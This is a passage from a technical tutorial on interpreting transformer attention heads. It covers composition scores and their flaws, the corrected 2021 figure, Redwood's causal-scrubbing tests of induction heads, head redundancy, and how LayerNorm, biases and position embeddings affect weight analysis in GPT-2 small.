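The post's author asks whether matching directions are the only way to get a score of 1 when the matrices have full rank and distinct singular values. They are. The squared cosines between two complete sets of perpendicular directions form a table whose rows and columns each sum to 1. By a theorem of Birkhoff, any such table is an average of one-to-one pairings. The pairing that matches strongest with strongest, second with second and so on gives the largest sum, and if the singular values are all different, every other pairing gives a smaller one. A score of 1 therefore requires that pairing alone.

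The author also considers the determinant, which measures how a matrix changes volume, but it is zero for any low-rank product. The post mentions a measure based on information theory only as a plan.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* uses a score that ignores the singular values. The projection kernel is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles between two subspaces. These are the angles between the subspaces' best-aligned directions, taken one pair at a time. For K-composition, it compares the directions that $W_O^g$ writes with those that $W_K^h$ reads, and leaves out $W_V^g$ and $W_Q^h$. If two heads share $k$ directions and the rest are perpendicular, the kernel is $k$. Random heads score about 5.3, so a single clean channel, which scores 1, is below the baseline here too.

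The paper tests both measures on a two-layer attention-only model, using the two strongest previous-token heads and the two strongest induction heads. The kernel is large only for the two pairs that link a previous-token head to the top induction head. The composition score is large for only one of those pairs and gives relatively higher values to many unrelated pairs. This favours the kernel, but one small model with a known circuit is limited evidence. The kernel also ignores strength, so it counts a direction that $g$ barely writes to as much as the one $g$ writes to most strongly. The paper also compares the two measures on GPT-2 small.

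### What the score leaves out

The composition score is calculated from norms, so it doesn't depend on the sign of the composition product. In the hand-built circuit for A B C A, the K-composition product has a block $5I$, which makes the induction head attend to positions that follow an earlier copy of the current token. Replacing it with $-5I$ makes the head avoid those positions. Replacing it with 5 times a permutation matrix could make A match a record of B. The score is $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ in all three cases, so we need the matching test or the eigenvalues from the last section to tell them apart.

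Like the matching test, the score does not depend on where the earlier head attends. If the previous-token head attended to the start token instead, the circuit would stop working, but the score would stay the same.

Dividing by the norms also removes the overall size of each matrix, so multiplying $W_O^g$ by 0.001 makes the head's output negligible without changing its score. The score also weights every input direction equally, although activations on real text vary more along some directions than others. Elhage and colleagues found that in wide models the embeddings are concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the stream's dimensions. A head's strongest channel may therefore read a direction along which the activations hardly vary.

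One remedy is to weight the matrices by data. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a data-weighted similarity between heads' OV matrices and compares it with a baseline from random matrices. That measure asks whether two heads use the same subspaces, which is a different question from whether one head's output reaches another's input. But students can add the same kind of weighting to a composition score. If $C$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the stream vectors $x$ that $g$ receives, then

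$$\mathbb{E}\,\|HGx\|^2 = \|HG\,C^{1/2}\|_F^2$$

The right-hand side weights each input direction by how much the stream uses it. It still leaves out attention, and it loses the advantage of needing no text.

The score depends on the particular weights as well as the computation they perform, so it can change even when the model's behaviour doesn't. Without LayerNorm, we can multiply one dimension of the residual stream by 10 wherever a component writes to it, and divide by 10 wherever a component reads it, without changing any logit. For the equal-strength heads that share one direction, we can shrink the 63 other directions that $g$ writes by a factor of 10, and stretch the 63 other directions that $h$ reads by the same factor. This divides both heads' weights for those directions by 10. Once we have adjusted the rest of the model to compensate, both matrices have a norm of $\sqrt{1 + 63/100}$,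 and the score has risen from 0.016 to 0.61.

LayerNorm rules out most such rescalings, because they would change the standard deviation it divides by. But it also introduces choices about how to preprocess the weights. According to *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, TransformerLens by default merges LayerNorm's learned weights into the neighbouring matrices and subtracts the mean from everything that writes to the stream. Neither step changes the model's predictions, but both change the matrices used to compute the score. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports that this preprocessing changes composition scores substantially. Two students who load the same model with different settings can therefore get different rankings.

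Finally, there may be a channel that the model hardly uses, for instance because other terms in the attention score outweigh it. A high score is a good reason to examine a pair of heads more closely, but students have to run the model with the connection removed to find out whether it matters.

### The error in the 2021 figure

The best-known composition scores were wrong when first published. In the original figure by Elhage and colleagues, the only significant composition in their two-layer model was K-composition, and only one first-layer head took part in it. They concluded that most heads weren't involved in substantial composition and acted roughly like extra skip-trigram heads. They later found a bug in a library they had written to speed up calculations with low-rank matrices, and published a correction alongside the paper.

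The bug came from a misapplied identity. Reversing a product of two matrices preserves its non-zero eigenvalues, which is the basis of the eigenvalue shortcut in the last section, and its trace, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. The library applied the same reversal to the Frobenius norm, where it fails. Take

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

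Then

$$W_{QK} W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both products have a trace of 0 and only zero eigenvalues, but the first has a Frobenius norm of 1 and the second has a Frobenius norm of 0. The Frobenius norm depends on singular values, which can change when the order of multiplication is reversed.

The library moved one factor from one end of the product to the other. For K-composition, the intended quantity was

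$$\|W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h W_O^g W_V^g\|_F$$

and the library computed one of these instead:

$$\|W_K^h W_O^g W_V^g W_Q^{h\top}\|_F \qquad \text{or} \qquad \|W_V^g W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h W_O^g\|_F$$

Both contain the product $W_V^g W_Q^{h\top}$, which does not appear in the composition score. This product compares the directions that $g$ copies from with the directions that the query of $h$ reads.

To see the effect, give each head a single dimension in a stream of two numbers. Head $g$ copies the first number into the second, so $W_V^g = (1\;\;0)$ and $W_O^g = (0\;\;1)^\top$. The key of $h$ reads the second number, so $W_K^h = (0\;\;1)$. The query can read either number:

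| The query of $h$ reads | $W_Q^h$ | Intended norm | Norm from the buggy library |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first number | $(1\;\;0)$ | 1 | 1 |
| the second number | $(0\;\;1)$ | 1 | 0 |

The key uses what $g$ wrote in both rows, so both are equally strong cases of K-composition. The second row is the 2 by 2 example above. Only the first row resembles induction, where the previous-token head copies token identity and the induction head's query also reads token identity. As Elhage and colleagues explain, the faulty measure gives high scores to this structure and filters out other kinds of composition. That made the induction circuit stand out clearly, but it also made the rest of the model seem to contain less composition than it did.

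There is a correct shortcut, which also uses only 64 × 64 matrices. With $X = W_K^h W_O^g$,

$$\|W_Q^{h\top} X\, W_V^g\|_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(W_Q^h W_Q^{h\top}\, X\, W_V^g W_V^{g\top}\, X^\top\right)$$

The reversal is valid here because it happens inside a trace. TransformerLens' *transformer lens.FactoredMatrix* documents a class that stores a low-rank matrix as two factors, $A$ and $B$. The class provides the reverse product $BA$ and functions for the eigenvalues and the norm. A student who takes the norm of $BA$ to save time will repeat the 2021 mistake.

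In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is additional composition. Mainly, two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues consider this consistent with the more complex induction circuits they had seen in other models.

The correction weakens their claim that most heads don't compose, and their remark about the faulty figure that most heads score well below random matrices. It affects their eigenvalue test less. They chose the induction heads using the faulty measure, which in the one-dimensional example equals the magnitude of the product's only possible non-zero eigenvalue. The choice may therefore have favoured heads with large eigenvalues, but not specifically positive ones. Separate evidence supports their conclusion that V-composition matters little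 in this model, since removing the virtual heads' contributions had only a small effect on the loss.

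## How much of the small model does the two-head account explain?

Several groups of researchers have removed connections between heads from a running two-layer model and measured how much worse its predictions became.

### Removing paths by length

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether the 144 virtual heads of their two-layer model matter in aggregate, even if each is negligible alone. A virtual head exists only in the expanded equation, so there is no activation to set to zero. Instead, they run the model several times on the same text:

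1. Run the model normally and record every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns forced. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place, and record the loss.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run, and record the loss.
4. Repeat step 3 until the paths include every layer.

A toy example shows why this works. The stream is a single number that starts at 1. The first-layer head multiplies what it reads by 2, the second-layer head multiplies what it reads by 3, and each adds its result to the stream. The intact model ends at 12, the sum of the direct path (1), the two single-head paths (2 and 3) and the virtual head (6).

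| Run | Added to the stream | Final stream | Outputs saved | Paths included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 2 and 3 | direct |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 2 and 9 | direct, single heads |
| 4 | 2 and 9 | 12 | not needed | all |

Each run allows paths one head longer than the run before. The fall in loss from run 2 to run 3 is the marginal effect of the single heads, and the fall from run 3 to run 4 is the marginal effect of the virtual heads. An attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads has about 23 trillion paths but would need only 14 runs.

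In the model that Elhage and colleagues tested, virtual heads had a small marginal effect. When they split the single-head terms by layer, the second layer mattered more. They concluded that analysis should focus on the direct path and the individual heads, especially those in the second layer.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the result doesn't show how much Q- and K-composition matter, as Elhage and colleagues say explicitly. An induction head still attends to the right token in run 2, when every first-layer output is zero, so the test includes the benefit of K-composition in the second-layer head's effect. K-composition may be the reason the second layer matters most. Elhage and colleagues suggest that variants of the algorithm could isolate Q- and K-composition.

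The loss for a group of paths also doesn't show what individual weights do. For example, the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a one-layer model in which the largest direct-path weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions". The token "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight only makes predictions worse.

### Restricting what the induction heads receive

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested the two-head account with causal scrubbing. This method replaces every input that is irrelevant under a hypothesis with the same input computed on a different, randomly chosen text. If the hypothesis is right, the model's loss should stay the same.

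The model had two attention layers with eight heads each, LayerNorm, no MLPs and shortformer positions. The researchers used the attention patterns to pick L0H0 as the previous-token head and L1H5 and L1H6 as induction heads. They tested only on web-text tokens after which induction tends to predict the next token better than bigram statistics do.

The loss at these tokens was 0.160. When both induction heads' outputs came from another text, it rose to 0.213. Redwood scored each hypothesis by how much of this gap it recovered:

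$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{0.213 - \text{loss under the hypothesis}}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

The first hypothesis was the standard account. An induction head's query and value come only from the token embedding at their own positions, and its key comes only from what L0H0 copied from the previous position. Even L0H0's attention pattern came from another text, since a pure previous-token head should attend the same way on any text. Redwood tested the three restrictions separately and then together, and loosened them in steps:

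| What the induction heads could use | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 2. Also other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 3. Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 4. Also the real outputs of L0H0 and three same-token heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
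| 5. As 3, with same-token heads treated as attending to themselves | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 6. As 5, with a rule for L0H0's exceptions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account recovered about a third of the induction heads' contribution. Some members of Olsson's team guessed roughly this figure when Redwood described the experiment to them, so they didn't expect the simple mechanism they had popularized to be complete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, still calls the two kinds of head "sufficient to implement the induction behaviour in the two-layer small model". That is true of a hand-built circuit, but trained heads use more than this mechanism on ordinary text.

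In every row, the last figure is within two points of the product of the other three. For the standard account, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. The errors in queries, keys and values therefore seem to compound almost independently, so three approximations that each look tolerable can combine into a poor account.

### What the simple account leaves out

The largest error is in the queries, where the standard account allows no first-layer input at all. First-layer heads often attend partly to their own position. The result is a fixed transformation of the current token's embedding, which arrives in the stream alongside the embedding itself. During training, the induction head's weights can adapt to this sum. If head $g$ gives its own position an average attention of $\bar a_g$, then, with LayerNorm set aside, the induction head receives something close to

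$$\Big(I + \sum_g \bar a_g\, W_{OV}^g\Big) W_E\, t_i$$

instead of $W_E t_i$. This is formally Q-composition, but it brings in no information from other positions. A student can put the matrix in front of $t_i$ in place of $W_E$ on the query side of the matching test. If the test then finds more matches, the plain embedding was the wrong input.

The size of this error also depends on what replaces the other heads' outputs. Outputs from another text remove the right information and also add a transformed version of the wrong token. Outputs averaged over many texts would remove the same information without pointing to any particular wrong token. So the 51 per cent reflects both missing and misleading information.

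The third row lets the heads match more than one token, such as both " D" and "urs" in "Mrs. Dursley … Mr. Durs". Redwood tried several sets of positions and found that the smallest set that captured nearly all of the effect was the current token and the two before it. This fits the additional composition in Elhage and colleagues' corrected figure.

The fourth row concerns heads that attend to every copy of the current token. At the last " Democratic" in one text, L0H2 attended to all the earlier ones too. This looks like a search through the text, but all copies have the same embedding, and shortformer keeps positions out of the values. If the head attends only to copies, its weights sum to 1 and its output is

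$$\sum_{j} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j = W_{OV}\, x_i$$

exactly as if it had attended to itself. Taking the attention pattern from another text destroys this equivalence, because the copies are in different places there. The fifth row instead sets the same-token heads' attention entirely to their own position. It recovers slightly less loss than the fourth but makes a much more specific claim, which is why Redwood preferred it.

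The last row deals with irregularities in the attention of L0H0, the previous-token head. In "I've", where the apostrophe takes up two tokens, L0H0 attends from "ve" back past the apostrophe to "I". After "a" or "an" it often attends two tokens back, and on a full stop it attends more to the full stop itself. Redwood used a short list of such tokens to sort positions into typical and atypical, and took L0H0's attention only from positions of the same type. This raised the total to 89 per cent, although the researchers considered the rule crude.

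### A stricter test on every token

Redwood's first study measured average loss, which allows errors to cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Redwood, give the example of a text that mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival". At the second "Newport", the intact model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction. A model with weakened induction heads does better there, and this gain offsets losses elsewhere in the average.

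Their model has the same architecture and head numbers as the small model, and is probably the same one. They tested the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 texts with a related method called path patching, which replaces the input to selected paths through the network. They measured the absolute change in loss at each token, so that improvements also count against a hypothesis.

The standard account explained 28.2 per cent by this measure. Adding information from the first-layer heads about the relevant token raised the figure to 48.6 per cent, and a window of three tokens raised it to 55.2 per cent.

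Much of the remaining error came from a second behaviour in L1H5, which the paper calls parroting. The head attends to earlier tokens that tend to recur, such as names, whether or not the token before them matches the current one. It then copies them, much like the copying heads in a one-layer model. Allowing the keys to use the source token itself brought the total to 73.5 per cent. In the paper's breakdown by token group, the account without parroting explains 76 per cent of the effect where induction helps, but only 46 per cent where copying any earlier token helps. These figures work out to 44 per cent for all tokens, not 55.2, so they probably use a different baseline, but the difference between the groups is large.

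The induction score from the courses can't detect parroting, because it is measured on repeated random tokens, which have no tendency to recur beyond the repetition. In the weights, parroting belongs to the one term of the attention score that compares two plain embeddings. Students skip this term if they look only at the K-composition product.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also point out that a high score shows the chosen paths are sufficient, but other paths may still contribute. For example, if five identical voters decide by majority, an account that includes only three of them predicts every result. Attention heads can be redundant in the same way.

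### Several heads sharing the work

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied this redundancy in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), using a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Each sequence contains a picture of a handwritten character and its label, a second picture and its label, and a final picture that matches one of the first two. The model must give the matching label. Labels change at random between sequences, so the model can't memorize them and has to look back at the earlier pairs.

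The trained model was right 99.99 per cent of the time, and all eight second-layer heads showed some induction behaviour. Removing head 3, the strongest, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, while removing any other single head had almost no effect. Accuracy was around 98 per cent with head 3 as the only second-layer head, and about the same with the other seven but not head 3. Removing heads only one at a time could therefore lead a student to conclude wrongly that the other seven do nothing, so Singh and colleagues recommend also testing heads by switching off all the others.

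The first layer was also redundant. Heads 1, 2 and 5 were all previous-token heads, but removing them one at a time made only head 2 look important. Several pairs worked when the researchers left on only one head in each layer and kept the second layer's values intact. Head 2 could feed second-layer heads 1, 2 and 3, head 5 could feed heads 1 and 3, and head 1 could feed head 3. The best pair alone reached 90 per cent. Composition scores identified the strongest connections but were much noisier than these ablations.

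The biggest departure from the standard account was in V-composition. Singh and colleagues removed groups of first-layer heads while restoring either the second layer's attention patterns or its values from an intact run:

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with patterns restored | Accuracy with values restored |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 5 (previous-token heads) | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

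The previous-token heads affect where the second layer attends, as expected. The other five heads affect what the second layer copies, and without them the model does worse than guessing between the two labels it has seen. Virtual heads had little effect in the model of Elhage and colleagues. In Redwood's study, the values needed almost nothing beyond the token itself. The five heads may not be moving information between positions here either, since a head that attends to its own position also changes the values. The ablation set outputs to zero, which can disrupt LayerNorm and may exaggerate the drop.

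This model is further from a language model than its architecture suggests. Its residual stream has only 64 dimensions, a separate frozen network processes its pictures, and it has five labels instead of a vocabulary of 50,000. The training loss also covered only the final prediction in sequences of fixed length, so learning grammar, longer matches or parroting would not have reduced it. The main results held across five random initializations, but this doesn't show they hold for text.

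Redundancy also varies between tasks. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) removed second-layer heads one at a time from another small model. Removing head 4, which had a low induction score, badly damaged performance, while removing any of the others had little effect. A head can therefore be essential to a model even when its attention score is low.

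### What has to form during training

Induction heads usually appear suddenly, after a long period in which the loss barely moves. Singh and colleagues explain this with a toy model that multiplies several learned quantities together. With three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and a target of 1, the loss and the push on $a$ are

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (1 - abc)\,bc$$

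Each part learns slowly until the others work. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.01, the push on $a$ is about 0.0001. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the push is 0.99, and $a$ approaches its target smoothly.

To find the corresponding parts of the induction circuit, the researchers made some of its steps perfect from the start of training and watched how the rest developed. When they did this only for the previous-token attention pattern, the loss still dropped suddenly. It fell smoothly only when they did the same for more steps, which suggests that three parts must form together: the first layer's attending and copying, the second layer's matching, and the second layer's copying of the label to the output.

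Adding labels slowed the learning of copying but didn't affect matching, while adding picture classes did the reverse. Individual heads made copying errors even with perfect attention, although earlier work had mostly treated this last step as easy. Some of the weaker heads were better at the labels that head 3 got wrong. This supports summing the OV matrices of several induction heads before testing whether they copy.

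*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives the same three parts mathematically. In its simplified model, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, and only three of them grow large: one for attending to the previous item, one for matching and one for output. Training only these three gives nearly the same learning curve. The paper also proves that output forms first, then matching, then previous-token attention, and that the total time grows with the square of the number of item-label pairs. The output part can form early because even untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context, which includes the correct label.

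Other recent work on synthetic tasks partly supports the two-head account. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), first-layer heads become previous-token heads and second-layer heads become induction heads just as the loss falls, although this evidence comes from attention patterns. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds that the first layer represents the current and previous states together, and describes the usual account of matching as "often presumed".

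The two-head account comes closest to a full description in the 19-parameter model, but that model's design excludes most of what Redwood found. Each layer has one head, so no other first-layer head can contribute to the queries. The model also stores each layer's output in separate dimensions instead of adding it to the residual stream, and it uses random vectors, which contain no grammar or word preferences for it to learn.

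## What do LayerNorm, position embeddings and MLPs change in GPT-2 small?

Researchers kept the two-layer models simple so that their weight products would be easy to read, but even in them the simple account of induction covered only part of what the heads do. GPT-2 small lacks most of these simplifications. It applies LayerNorm to the input of every attention layer and every MLP, has biases in its linear maps, adds position vectors to the residual stream, and has an MLP after each of its 12 attention layers. A little algebra can fold some of these additions into the weights, but the rest depend on the text.

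### Folding LayerNorm into the weights

Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the average and standard deviation of a stream vector's 768 entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ LayerNorm's learned scale and bias, and $\odot$ entry-by-entry multiplication. Then

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma(x)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

With three entries instead of 768, the vector (5, 1, 3) has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.63, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives (1.22, −1.22, 0). Doubling the vector or adding 10 to every entry first would give the same result.

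Only the division is nonlinear. Subtracting the average is the same as multiplying by the matrix $C = I - \tfrac{1}{768}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and the learned scale is a diagonal matrix $D$ with $\gamma$ on its diagonal. A head's query is then

$$q = W_Q\,\mathrm{LN}(x) + b_Q = \underbrace{W_Q D C}_{\tilde W_Q}\,\frac{x}{\sigma(x)} + \underbrace{W_Q\beta + b_Q}_{\tilde b_Q}$$

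and keys and values work the same way. This is LayerNorm folding. The folded matrices include everything fixed about LayerNorm and leave only a division by $\sigma(x)$. Elhage and colleagues ignored LayerNorm in their equations for this reason, since it merges into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling".

Every component reads the stream through $C$, so adding the same number to all 768 entries doesn't change what any component reads. The stream therefore has 767 usable dimensions, and the centring functions in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* remove the unused one.

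Folding matters for composition because the later head's $D$ and $C$ come between the two heads' matrices. For K-composition, the folded product is

$$\tilde W_{QK}^h\, \tilde W_{OV}^g = \left(C D_h W_{QK}^h D_h C\right)\left(W_{OV}^g D_g C\right)$$

Suppose $h$'s key reads two dimensions equally. One earlier head writes to the first dimension, and another writes equally strongly to the second. Judging by the raw weights, both heads contribute equally to $h$'s key. But if $\gamma$ is 1 for the first dimension and 0.2 for the second, the first head's contribution is five times as large.

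The default folding and centring described earlier apply only to TransformerLens' older loader. Version 3 added a loader that keeps the raw weights unless the user switches on a compatibility mode. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that raw weights give wrong results for direct logit attribution, so an old course notebook can produce different numbers after switching loaders.

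### What the remaining scale does to attention

Leaving biases aside, the attention score in GPT-2 small is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{x_i^\top\, \tilde W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

The query's scale, $\sigma_i$, divides every score for destination $i$, so it acts as a temperature. A larger value flattens the attention pattern but doesn't change the ranking of the sources.

The key's scale, $\sigma_j$, differs between sources and can change their order. If two sources both have raw scores of 4, with $\sigma_i = 1$ and key scales of 1 and 2, their final scores are 4 and 2. The first then gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much attention as the second, although a weight product would rank them equally. If the second source had a raw score of 6, its final score would be 3, still below the first source's 4. Doubling the query's scale in the original example gives scores of 2 and 1,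 which reduces the attention ratio to 2.7 but keeps the order.

A composed term contains even more scales. If $g$ copies from position $k$ to position $j$, and $h$ uses the result in its key, the contribution to the score is

$$\frac{1}{8}\,A^g_{jk}\;\frac{x_i^\top\,\tilde W^h_{QK}\,\tilde W^g_{OV}\,x_k}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j\,\sigma'_k}$$

where $\sigma'_k$ is the scale at $g$'s layer and the other two are the scales at $h$'s layer. Any component that lengthens the stream at $j$ increases $\sigma_j$ and so weakens $g$'s signal there. The product of $g$'s and $h$'s matrices can't show this, because the third component isn't in it.

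*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) cites earlier work showing that $\sigma$ changes little from one text to another, except at the first token and at end-of-text tokens. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in layer 3 of GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's stream vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600, nearly ten times the length at other positions. A head that writes the same vector everywhere would therefore influence later layers much less at the first position.

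### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If $\sigma$ were constant, LayerNorm would fold into the weights completely. Heimersheim replaced $\sigma$ with a fixed average in GPT-2 small. Doing this in all layers at once broke the model beyond repair, so he replaced one LayerNorm at a time and fine-tuned the model in between. He treated the inputs to queries and keys separately from the inputs to values, which were more sensitive. The first token and end-of-text tokens had their own constant until late in the process. The procedure used about 500 million tokens and took about two hours on one GPU.

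Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. The table compares the loss of each model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with that of a control that had the same fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm:

| Model | With LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (Heimersheim) | 2.966 | 3.000 | 0.034 |
| Small (Baroni and colleagues) | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
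| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

On The Pile, a broader collection of text, Heimersheim's gap was 0.05. He estimated that a gap of this size is like shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters. GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a median loss of 1.09 on The Pile, close to the original's 1.01, but its mean loss was 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences.

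These experiments show that a model of GPT-2's size can predict text nearly as well with constant scales. Fine-tuning changed the weights, so the experiments don't rule out that the original GPT-2 uses its variable scales. The 2025 version of the paper by Baroni and colleagues concludes that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The later conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, makes the more cautious claim that LayerNorm isn't essential for comparable performance in these models.

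Baroni and colleagues also found evidence that the original models use the scale. GPT-2 Medium has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which have large weights but change all logits by about the same amount. Such a change has almost no effect on the softmax output, so judging by a weight product, these neurons would seem to do almost nothing. But they lengthen the final stream vector, so the last LayerNorm divides by a larger scale and shrinks all the logits. For example, a token whose logit is 4 higher than another's gets 98 per cent of their combined probability, and doubling the scale reduces this to 88 per cent. Replacing these neurons' activations with their averages increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also more confident, with an average prediction entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original.

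The final LayerNorm may have a special role in training too. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) gradually removed normalization from inside small models while training them on children's stories. This raised the models' losses by only 0.7 to 1.5 per cent. Removing the final normalization as well made training more fragile. Without it, a model that already ranks the right token first can reduce its loss by lengthening the final vector, which makes every prediction more confident. An extra loss term that held the length near a fixed target largely prevented this.

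The variable scale also affects direct logit attribution, which measures a head's share of a logit while holding $\sigma$ fixed. Consider a toy LayerNorm that skips centring and divides a vector by its length, with the first number of the result as the logit. If the final stream is (15, 8), its length is 17 and the logit is 15/17 = 0.88. If a head contributed (9, 0), its attribution is 9/17 = 0.53. Removing the head leaves (6, 8), which has length 10 and gives a logit of 0.60, so the true effect is only 0.28. The effect is smaller than the attribution because the smaller divisor enlarges everything that remains. As a comment on the blog post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* notes, the final LayerNorm contributes in this way to self-repair, where the rest of a model compensates for a missing part.

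Baroni and colleagues compared the two quantities for every head in GPT-2 small, using the logit of the correct token. The average error was 49 per cent of the average true effect, compared with zero in the model without LayerNorm. The error may be smaller for the difference between two logits, because a change of scale can also shift all logits by the same amount, and subtracting one logit from another removes that shift. Wang and colleagues left out the final LayerNorm when they measured how strongly heads wrote in the direction of a name, and report similar results when they tried including it.

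A student can therefore do exact weight analysis on a version of GPT-2 small without LayerNorm, at least as far as the scale is concerned. Heimersheim says it is unknown whether the findings apply to the original, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using their models as stand-ins for it.

### Which biases matter?

Folding LayerNorm adds its bias $\beta$ to the biases of the queries, keys and values. Writing $\hat x = x/\sigma(x)$ and dropping the tildes, the product of a query and a key has four terms:

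| Term | Depends on the source? | Effect on attention |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat x_i^\top W_{QK}\,\hat x_j$ | yes | remains |
| $b_Q^\top W_K\,\hat x_j$ | yes | remains |
| $\hat x_i^\top W_Q^\top b_K$ | no | cancels |
| $b_Q^\top b_K$ | no | cancels |

The last two terms, which contain the key bias, add the same number to every source's score, which doesn't change the softmax's output. We could therefore delete every key bias in GPT-2 without changing its predictions.

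The query bias raises the attention scores of some sources for every destination. It could, for instance, make a head attend to the first token unless another token matches better. A student who looks only at the QK matrix would miss this effect.

The query bias also means that the query's scale isn't purely a temperature, because it divides the QK matrix term but not the bias term. Suppose the QK matrix gives two sources scores of 4 and 0, the query bias gives them 0 and 3, and both key scales are 1. With a query scale of 1, the totals are 4 and 3, so the first source gets more attention. With a query scale of 2, the totals are 2 and 3, so the second source gets more.

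To keep the biases in a weight analysis, we can add a 769th entry to the stream that always equals 1. The QK matrix then becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} W_{QK} & W_Q^\top b_K \\ b_Q^\top W_K & b_Q^\top b_K \end{pmatrix}$$

where the last entry of $\hat x$ stays at 1 instead of being divided by $\sigma$. The matrix still has rank at most 64. TransformerLens uses this construction when it refactors the QK matrix into more readable queries and keys.

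Value biases are simpler because attention weights sum to 1, so a head adds the same $W_O b_V$ to the stream wherever it attends. TransformerLens moves these constants from all 12 heads into one bias for the whole layer. If a student sets a head's output to zero without doing this first, the model also loses a constant that doesn't depend on where the head attends. Wang and colleagues replace outputs with averages instead, partly because later components may rely on the average as an implicit bias.

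A constant in the residual stream can still affect later layers. If a layer adds the same vector $c$ at every position, a later head's keys contain $c/\sigma_j$, which varies between source positions $j$. Without LayerNorm, this contribution would be the same for every source and cancel in the softmax.

The bias of the final LayerNorm adds a fixed amount to each token's logit. In TransformerLens' notebook on Wang and colleagues' task, this bias raises the logit of " John" by 1 relative to " Mary", which multiplies the odds of " John" over " Mary" by 2.7 regardless of the input. The notebook controls for this by running each sentence twice, once with each name as the right answer.

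### Positions in the residual stream

GPT-2 small adds a learned vector $p_i$ for each of its 1,024 positions to the token embedding, so a head's values can include position information. If a head in the first layer attends from $i$ to $j$, it writes $W_{OV}W_E t_j + W_{OV}\,p_j$, ignoring scale, and a later head can use either term.

In the two-layer models, a head that attended to every copy of the current token might as well have attended to itself. In GPT-2's first layer, again ignoring the scale, the output of such a head is

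$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,(W_E t_j + p_j) = W_{OV}W_E\,t_i + W_{OV}\sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j$$

The second term is new. If the copies are at positions 3 and 9 and get equal attention, the head retrieves the average of $p_3$ and $p_9$, which gives later layers some information about where the copies were.

Pointer arithmetic becomes possible for the same reason, and part of Wang and colleagues' circuit resembles it. In a typical example, the text introduces Mary and John and says that John gave a drink to someone, and the model has to name Mary. Wang and colleagues describe the duplicate-token heads as writing the position of the earlier "John", and the induction heads as outputting a pointer to it. However, the mean-field measurements mentioned earlier showed almost no positional signal in L0H5, another duplicate-token head, so duplicate-token heads may not all work alike.

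With position embeddings, the token-by-token table $W_E^\top P\, W_E$ covers only one part of each composition product $P$. Other blocks compare positions with positions and tokens with positions. The OV circuit also gains a table, $W_U W_{OV} W_{pos}$, with 50,257 rows and 1,024 columns. It gives the effect on each logit of attending to a given position, whatever token is there.

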